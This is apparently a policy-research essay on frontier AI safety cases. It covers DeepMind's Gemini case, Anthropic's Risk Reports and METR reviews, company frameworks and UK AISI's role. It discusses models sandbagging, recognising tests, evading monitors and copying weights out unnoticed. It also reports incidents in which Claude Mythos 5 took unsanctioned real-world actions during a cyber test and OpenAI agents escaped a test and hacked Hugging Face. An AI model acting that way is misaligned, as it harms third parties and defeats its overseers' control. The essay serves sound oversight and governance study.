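The reviewers found that nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model has to change a configuration file before it can finish its task. They counted about three distinct tests in total. All of the tests also fit into a single session, whereas a model with a memory might learn about its surroundings over weeks.

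The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim. They considered two others, on which Gemini scored about 44% and 35%, weak evidence against it. DeepMind had warned readers to treat its human baselines with caution and called its pass marks somewhat arbitrary.

Sandbagging is a more basic problem, because a model that understood the tests and had a reason to look harmless would fail them just as a model with no situational awareness would. According to the reviewers, DeepMind acknowledged this danger but did not try to bring out hidden abilities, either by fine-tuning, which is the cyber template's remedy, or by any other method. The test results therefore show only a minimum level of ability.

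The reviewers also modelled the whole system as eleven components, including tools, memory, monitoring and human approval, and objected that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. This is slightly unfair, since DeepMind ran Gemini as an agent with extra software for planning. But that agent did not have the tools, memory and permissions it might have inside Google, and a change in any of them could make it more capable.

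More tests would not remove all the doubt. The reviewers note that in safety engineering, a system that could cause severe harm typically needs a failure probability of around one in a billion. A developer would need about three billion trials without a failure to show that with 95% confidence by testing alone. Other industries therefore combine tests with evidence about design, manufacturing and the organisation, whereas DeepMind relied almost entirely on tests.

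DeepMind intended the safety case to cover Gemini's immediate successors for at most four months. During that time, the company would be trying to improve the model's planning and its understanding of its surroundings, because customers want both. The reviewers would have liked the case to specify which observations would make it invalid sooner.

### Recommendations, and a second use of the case

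The reviewers concluded that the case had important gaps, but blamed the state of the field more than DeepMind. They recommend that a developer give outside reviewers:

- the decision that the safety case is meant to support, and a precise top-level claim;
- a description of the whole system, who will use it and how people will oversee it;
- a log of the hazards the developer has considered, with targets for reducing each risk;
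- its own view of which parts of the argument are weakest;
- the events that would make the case invalid;
- if possible, access to test records or the chance to run tests independently.

They also want the company, rather than its individual researchers, to sign the safety case, because the company takes responsibility for the release and people find it easier to criticise an organisation than a named colleague. Where a company has to keep details secret, it should say that they exist, explain what they contribute to the argument and show them to trusted reviewers.

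The team's experience suggests that a useful review could be much shorter. Its members spotted many of the main problems on their first reading. If they had been in closer contact with the developer, they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information, instead of spending weeks building their own description of the system. The two members who graded the strength of the evidence found the exercise instructive but the results not directly useful. Companies race to release models, so they might accept only a quick first round of review. The closest comparison the team knew of was METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports, where the reviewers had more contact with the company.

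In August 2026 some of the same people tried to apply DeepMind's case to another decision. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They used DeepMind's argument as a ready-made component, but withdrew its premise about oversight and had to consider new problems, such as faulty code in robots the company has already shipped.

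A customer like this could use safety cases from the developers of the models it buys, much as a carmaker uses safety documents from the maker of its brakes. Barrett and colleagues note that developers do not currently offer them. They also worry that managers may approve safety cases they do not understand, especially if an AI system wrote them. They propose that the decision-maker write down what they do and do not understand, which others can check with questions. Barrett and colleagues devised such questions but have not tried them on real managers.

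### Guiding the design instead of defending the result

The reviewers objected to relying on tests alone. Feakins and colleagues had made a similar criticism a month earlier in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argued that safety cases for AI, including the institute's, defend a finished model instead of guiding its design.

Feakins and colleagues see this as a threat to the whole reason for using safety cases in AI. Researchers borrowed the method because of its record in nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries. If they leave out the practices behind that record, the record is no longer evidence that the method will work for AI. Feakins and colleagues suggest that researchers who do this should find another name for their work.

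They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision someone has already made. They take the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan.

To avoid paper safety, they would have a developer identify each hazard early and try to eliminate it. If that is impossible, the developer makes the harm less likely or less serious. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept what remains. They illustrate this with a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

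1. The knowledge comes from the data in the first stage of training, and the developer cannot remove all of it because there is too much data.
2. The developer trains the model on human feedback so that it refuses dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so it adds further protections.
3. One of these is deliberative alignment, in which the model learns to reason about safety rules before it answers.
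4. Training on human feedback can also make a model flatter its users, so the risk owner has to decide whether to accept that side effect.

A safety case that began with tests of the finished model would probably leave out the first and last of these steps. The developer might never record that it could have filtered the training data more strictly, or that one safety measure had caused a different problem.

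Their larger case study is the argument in Goal Structuring Notation about weapons and deceptive alignment. Its goal is to show that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The evidence for each stage, from development to after deployment, comes from existing research on subjects such as filtering training data, blocking jailbreaks and monitoring for deception. A developer that could not fill in the development branch would know before it started training that it had a gap.

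The case study is less complete than the method it is meant to demonstrate. It covers two of many hazards, and its evidence comes from different groups' studies of different models. No single system has all of the protections in the diagram, so the case study is a sketch, like the institute's.

Some of the evidence that Feakins and colleagues discuss also leaves a lot of risk. They cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which deliberative alignment reduced scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the rest as residual risk. At a rate of 0.5% in real use, a model would scheme 5,000 times in a million tasks. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model could do each time, so the developer would still need an inability or control argument.

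Feakins and colleagues also identify a problem with assessing risks such as human extinction. Engineers often combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and if the severity is unlimited, even a tiny probability gives an unlimited risk. They propose the British "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, but this does not seem to solve the problem. If the possible harm is unlimited, no precaution is grossly disproportionate to its benefit, so the developer could never stop adding precautions.

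### The institute's reasons for partial sketches

The institute had never presented its documents as complete safety cases. Irving had proposed sketches as a way to show researchers which evidence was missing, and the institute had said that a full case would also need evidence about the developer itself. A researcher can study whether debate can train an honest model without first having a hazard log for a hypothetical company.

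This answers the criticism that the documents are incomplete, but not that they start too late. The cyber template begins with a system that is ready for testing, and a developer could complete every branch without explaining any design decisions. A company that copied it would learn to test well, but might assume that the rest of the safety case was optional. DeepMind's case, which shares much of the template's structure, includes almost nothing about how the company built Gemini.

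The criticism applies much less to the debate sketch. The sketch's argument is mostly about how to train the model, and its open problems are research tasks for people who design training methods. Someone who accepted the sketch would have to build the system differently from the start. The institute's own work therefore contains an example of what Feakins and colleagues want, though it is for a system that nobody can build yet.

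### Whether safety cases deserve priority

Even a well-designed safety case takes a lot of work, and researchers disagree about whether that work should be a priority. One anonymous expert thinks it probably should, because companies want to release systems that may be unsafe and should therefore have to argue that the systems are safe enough.

Joshua Clymer, who led an early paper on safety cases and the example on misuse safeguards, is more doubtful. He values safety cases mainly for making researchers think clearly. Writing one led him to worry about faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear in use. For example, a model might turn hostile once in a very large number of conversations and then persuade its other copies. But he thinks publishing a complete case is currently more work than it is worth, and that someone joining an AI company would usually do more good through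 ordinary alignment or control research.

Clymer and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research prefer risk reports for now. In a risk report, the developer describes the dangers it has found and the evidence about them, without having to conclude that the system is safe. Greenblatt doubts that companies could honestly reach that conclusion if very powerful AI arrives within about four years. They would need much better computer security and protection against scheming, and he does not expect them to slow down voluntarily if they fall short. He thinks evidence of danger would then be more useful than an incomplete argument for safety. His colleague Buck Shlegeris thinks that safety researchers in general focus too much on futures in which companies and governments are willing to accept burdensome precautions.

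Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is criticising safety cases as AI researchers currently write them. They argue that in a good safety case, the developer collects evidence about risk throughout development, which is what he asks for. Their reply weakens his worry about biased researchers, but it does not affect his prediction that companies will go ahead without a convincing case, because a better method would not give anyone the power to stop them.

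DeepMind's safety case was clear enough for six part-time outside reviewers to find specific errors in it, which they could hardly have done with only a list of test scores. But nobody outside the company knows whether the case affected the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, or whether it would have if the tests had gone badly.

Ten days before the review appeared, Google changed its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to treat stealth and situational awareness as a "tracked" capability level, at which the risk of misalignment may begin to arise. Google will periodically assess the remaining risk from a model that reaches this level, and can consider how the model tends to behave as well as what it can do. Google requires a safety case only at higher levels, such as the ability to automate the work of its AI researchers. If a future Gemini passed the tests in DeepMind's published case, Google would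 therefore have to assess the model's risk under the framework, but would not have to write a new safety case.

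## What developers and the UK government adopted, 2024 to late 2026

By late 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had each mentioned safety cases in their safety frameworks, promised to write one, and published a document that resembled one. OpenAI had rules for a similar document under another name. No developer had shown publicly that a safety case determined whether it released a model.

### The wording of the frameworks

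Google DeepMind has the most explicit rule. In May 2024, days before the Seoul summit, it published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, which listed possible protections for models with dangerous capabilities, including a "safety case with red team validation". The company would use a safety case to set a target for how strong a model's safeguards must be, and would release the model only after showing that the safeguards met it.

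In February 2025 Google made safety cases a standing procedure. Staff prepare one when a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra protections. An internal governance body must find the case adequate before general release, and staff keep it up to date afterwards. In September 2025 Google extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The 2026 version of the procedure still requires safety cases at the higher capability levels.

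Google requires a safety case only for a model that has reached a dangerous level. The institute's cyber template is for inability arguments, which are used to show that a model has not reached that level. Google's rules therefore don't require a safety case in the situation the template covers, although DeepMind chose to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The misuse example of May 2025 fits the requirement better because it starts from a model that could do harm.

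Anthropic made a similar promise in October 2024, in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company would write an "affirmative case" once a model could do the work of a junior AI researcher. The case would identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. When it announced the policy, Anthropic said that safety case methods from other industries had partly inspired its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards.

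In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not make what was, in effect, an inability argument. Its policy required these protections unless it could rule out that a model had reached the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4, although it had not established that the model needed the protections. Anthropic did not call its assessment a safety case.

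OpenAI uses other terms. Under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, staff write a Capabilities Report on what a model can do. If the model reaches a "High" threshold, they also write a Safeguards Report, which covers the routes to severe harm, the protections against each and the remaining risk. An internal advisory group reviews the reports and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. METR quotes OpenAI's rule that it does not deploy a model that reaches High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development.

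A Safeguards Report therefore serves much of the purpose of a safety case. OpenAI's framework lists claims the company could make to address the risk of misalignment, such as that the model cannot act harmfully on its own, that it shares human values or that people would catch it misbehaving. These resemble the inability, trustworthiness and control arguments that Clymer and colleagues described a year earlier. OpenAI has since released its Astra model, which it classifies as Critical in cybersecurity, so under the 2025 rules it had to argue that the safeguards were sufficient, though OpenAI itself decides what counts as sufficient.

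In December 2025 METR compared the policies of twelve companies under nine headings, such as capability thresholds, security and accountability. Safety cases were not one of the nine. Outside the three leading developers, the commitments vary a good deal in strength:

| Company | What it commits to |
|---|---|
| Meta | To "stop development" if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk |
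| Amazon | To "apply appropriate safeguards" when a model crosses a critical threshold |
| Microsoft | To rate capabilities from low to critical and use the ratings to inform decisions on protections and deployment |
| xAI | To thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize" |

Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting deployment, and eight include them for halting development. As METR describes these conditions, companies would halt if a dangerous capability emerged before suitable protections were in place, so someone first has to detect the danger. Under a safety case regime, the company halts unless it can argue that the model is safe. If a test is inconclusive or nobody has run it, the company would therefore halt only under a safety case regime. Anthropic followed the safety case approach with Claude Opus 4, at least in choosing protections.

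### Anthropic's Risk Reports

In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would carry out sabotage, and METR reviewed it. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell short and committing to regular risk reports.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August devotes more than 60 pages to misalignment alone. The argument has eight numbered claims, several of which Anthropic splits into sub-claims. They correspond closely to the types of argument in the safety case literature:

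| Claim | Content | Type of argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Inability |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Trustworthiness |
| 3 | Unknown, severe misalignment that pervades a model's behaviour is very unlikely | Trustworthiness |
| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low | Trustworthiness |
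| 5 | Anthropic is likely to prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Control |
| 6 | Anthropic is somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from unknown pervasive misalignment | Control |
| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Side-claim that the list of dangers is complete |
| 8 | The risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose is low | Separate argument about tampering |

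Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment. This review resembles the remaining type, deference to AI advisers. A misaligned Claude would have a reason to approve of the assessment, so Claude's approval would add little. Claude could still help by pointing out mistakes, because staff could check them.

The institute's cyber template contains only yes-or-no claims, whereas Anthropic grades most of its claims in words. Claim 3 has four sub-claims, each based on a different kind of evidence. Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that pervasive misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments in which researchers designed the training to produce misalignment suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely", and so does a study of the training that these particular models received. The alignment assessment of the finished models suggests that it is "unlikely". From these four sub-claims, Anthropic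 concludes that pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely".

The step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" is sound only if each kind of evidence adds something to the others. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the first three leave a 10% chance of pervasive misalignment, and that the assessment then finds nothing wrong. An aligned model would always pass. If a misaligned model would pass 20% of the time, the chance of misalignment falls to

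(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

If a misaligned model would pass 90% of the time because it recognises tests and behaves well in them, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment only to about 9%. Anthropic lists this problem as a limitation and acknowledges that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### METR's two reviews

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions in response to its comments.

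Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

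In effect, the reviewers accepted the conclusion because of Claim 1 and were much less persuaded by the claims about trustworthiness and control. Suppose that a model has a 2% chance of pervasive misalignment, that Anthropic's measures have a 40% chance of failing against such a model, and that there is a 10% chance that the model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe. These invented figures give a risk of

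0.02 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08%.

If the next model is certainly capable enough, the last figure becomes 1 and the risk rises to 0.8%, even though alignment and safeguards are no worse. The real increase could be larger, because a more capable model would also be better at passing alignment tests and evading monitors. Irving warned in August 2024 that inability arguments would not last, but two years later a reviewer of one of the most detailed documents any developer had published still relied mostly on inability.

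Hilton and colleagues had proposed that companies publish part of a safety case and share the whole of it in confidence. The review showed that the published part can give a more favourable impression than the whole. Some of the examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders learned this only because a reviewer had seen both versions and was free to report the difference.

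On 5 November METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), with much better access than it had for the first. Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended on the redacted material.

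METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on 15 July, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Thresholds are supposed to trigger protections, so a company and its reviewer could agree about the danger and still disagree about which rules apply. Anthropic had also updated this threshold and the one for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous Risk Report. Anyone comparing two reports therefore has to check whether the models, the threshold, or both changed.

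The August report is structured like a safety case, but it estimates how much risk was posed by models that Anthropic already had in July. The writer of a safety case asks for permission to go ahead, which the decision-maker can refuse. Anthropic describes a separate review process before it uses a model internally, and the report may well influence its next decision about internal use. The two METR reviews came out in October and November, too late to affect the July models, but they could affect how Anthropic assesses later ones.

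### How much came from the institute

Several groups developed these ideas at about the same time, which makes influence hard to trace. Clymer and colleagues published their paper in March 2024, and Google DeepMind put the term "safety case" in its framework three months before the institute announced its plan. Anthropic promised an affirmative case two months after the plan, but credited other industries with the idea. OpenAI's Safeguards Reports could have come from the same literature or from the company's need to record its decisions.

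The institute had opportunities to influence the companies. In August 2024 it was working on safety cases with two frontier labs that it did not name. A month later, it invited AI companies and researchers to a conference on designing and carrying out safety frameworks. Google's February 2025 procedure, which included a formal review before release, came after that conference and the cyber template. The institute may have influenced Google, but the timing also fits Google having worked out the details of its own idea.

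The evidence is better for research papers. Apollo Research's scheming paper had a co-author at the institute. It shares an author and a type of argument with DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November 2024 Roger Grosse of Anthropic published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, about models capable of sabotage. It used the sketch format that the institute had recommended in August, though Grosse may have arrived at it independently.

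The law may also explain why companies produced these documents. According to METR, California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must define measurable tiers of risk. Signatories must also explain to the EU's AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable, and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. This is close to the definition of a safety case, and it is backed by EU law. A company that writes such an explanation in 2026 may be doing so to satisfy the AI Office, not because of anything the institute published.

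### Research agreements and access to models

The institute cannot require developers to give it access to their models, so it depends on agreements with them. In September 2025 it described voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI on the security of their models. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind that December and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. The DeepMind agreement covers research on monitoring how models reason and on their social, emotional and economic effects. According to AISI, the Microsoft partnership covers tests of high-risk capabilities, tests of safeguards and research on society's resilience.

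These agreements produce evidence that a safety case would need, though none is mainly about writing safety cases. In November 2025 AISI reported alignment tests of three Claude models, one of them before release. In February 2026 its red team published an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In July AISI reported early lessons from attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Anthropic's fifth and sixth claims depend on monitors like these. An outside attack on them is stronger evidence than a company's own test, which is also why contractors are paid to attack safeguards in the misuse example.

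The institute needs access to the models to keep producing this evidence. In May 2026 a minister told Parliament, in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief, that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models. That was no longer true four months later, according to Jones (2026). *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* reported that Anthropic had for the first time released its most powerful model without giving it to the institute to test. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute continued to work closely with Anthropic and other companies.

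It is unclear from published accounts whether Anthropic, the US government or both kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute. Anthropic may have had little choice. It had made the model available only to a set of US organisations, and said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible. Over the summer the Trump administration had banned exports of the previous generation of the model, then lifted the ban. The institute had not lost access to every developer's models, since it tested OpenAI's Astra at about the same time.

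Later in September, the White House asked the frontier labs to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institute regained access after 17 days. A developer that planned to cite the institute's tests in a safety case would have had to delay the release, find another tester or go without the evidence. A careful writer of a safety case would now list the loss of an outside tester among the defeaters.

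Some cooperation continued throughout, even over an embarrassing incident. In the summer the institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, having turned off the model's cyber safeguards and deliberately given it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute disclosed this on 4 August and has since stopped enabling internet access as standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic and the institute published separate investigations on 23 October.

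The incident also exposed a gap in the programme's safety cases. The cyber template and the misuse example both treat testing as a source of evidence about deployment risk. Mythos 5 caused harm during the test, so the decision to test such a model needs its own safety argument. The developer or tester would have to show that the test environment can contain the model, with an argument like the debate sketch's about an offline data centre. On 1 October, AISI described changes to its test security and said more work remained.

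### The institute's publications after February 2025

The institute gradually stopped using safety cases as a heading for its work. Its blog has a safety case category, which in April 2026 contained three posts: Irving's plan, the introduction to the cyber template and the February 2025 post about company decisions. In late November 2026, the blog index listed about 70 posts published after those three, none of them in that category. AISI filed the May 2025 misuse safety case under "Red Team".

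AISI kept using the method within other projects. *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists safety case sketches among the methods of the team that studied autonomous systems. The team first mapped how people might lose control of an AI system, using techniques from nuclear power and aviation such as fault tree analysis, in which engineers work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The team then used safety case sketches to find gaps in developers' control measures and to identify future capabilities that would defeat those measures. Finally, it built tests for those capabilities.

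For example, a sketch might depend on the claim that a second AI model would notice if the first tried to copy itself out of the company. The team built a test in which a model must complete a legitimate task while stealing a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, without a monitoring model noticing. Once models start to pass, the developer can no longer rely on that claim. Using sketches this way helps even if no developer submits a safety case, because it shows researchers what to work on, which is the purpose Irving gave for sketches in 2024. It does not serve the other purpose, which was to help a company or regulator decide about a real system.

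By autumn 2026 the institute was using a different term, "best practice". In a speech at the UN General Assembly on 22 September, the prime minister promised to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, explains how the institute would contribute. It argues that recent progress has outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now arise earlier, while a model is still in development. The institute wants to work with developers and others to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

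AISI says the statement describes the "technical practices and controls" that developers most urgently need. Its introduction does not mention safety cases, and AISI says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Buhl and colleagues had expected regulators to draw best practices from earlier safety cases, but AISI lacks a stock of completed cases and is trying to establish best practices from three years of its own tests and research.

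Best practice has the same weakness as a checklist, because nobody has to argue that the controls are sufficient for a particular model. But a company under commercial pressure may find a list of controls much easier to adopt than a method it has to apply from scratch.

Monitoring is one of the first subjects. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 2 December 2026, defines the monitorability of an AI system as the degree to which people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, and that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. These doubts apply to any control argument that relies on monitoring, including Anthropic's. A developer that followed the best practice would still have to show how much its own monitors miss.

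### Parliament and pre-release evidence

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In September Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked the AI minister whether AI companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient. In the same letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked how confident the government was in developers' safety tests before release.

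According to the letter, the minister belongs to both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which suggests that the government had reorganised AISI's parent department. In October, AISI's website still described it as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

On 13 October the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind on topics including their work with the institute. It had just heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees about why they had left over safety concerns (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The institute and senior officials appeared last.

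The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November 2026. The committee praises the institute's work as "invaluable" but points out that the institute is not a regulator. It argues that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that the institute will see new models before release, that companies will disclose incidents, or that anyone will act when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements and makes recommendations on each.

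The gaps the committee identifies include the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release" and the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims, though neither its summary nor its list of gaps asks for safety cases by name. A law that filled both gaps would require a developer to show before release that its model is safe and would have someone outside the company check the evidence. Safety case regimes in nuclear power and rail do this too, but they also require an explicit argument for why the evidence shows that the system is safe. Without that argument, a company could meet a duty to provide evidence by handing over hundreds of test results and leaving the reviewer to work out what they prove.

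Several of the other gaps match problems the institute's writers ran into. The cyber template has no threshold for acceptable risk, and two years later the committee lists the lack of definitions of acceptable harm as the first gap. The committee argues that decisions about acceptable harm must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. It also wants legal powers to access models and to restrict or halt their deployment, whereas Buhl and colleagues had suggested that a government could add the power to block a release later.

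The committee recommends five approaches, including a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm. This duty resembles the stricter system that Buhl and colleagues described. To enforce it, a court or regulator would need an explanation of why a company thought its precautions were enough, and a company with a safety case would already have one.

Someone would have to review the evidence, and few people can. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British companies that test and verify AI systems become trusted providers. The institute would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical national infrastructure, and the UK's accreditation body would certify firms that met them. This might eventually supply the outside reviewers that safety cases need. It would also take the institute beyond its present role, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its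 technical staff.

British law would also apply to only some of the companies. The committee notes that most developers of the most advanced models are headquartered in the United States or China, outside the UK's jurisdiction. The UK could refuse to let a company sell a model in Britain without evidence of its safety, but the company could still train the model abroad and use it there. Nor would a ban on sales keep an open-weight model from reaching British users. The White House's request in September also suggests that the US government might object to disclosure. Alongside its report, the committee called for evidence on how the UK could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to help secure a global convention on AI safety.
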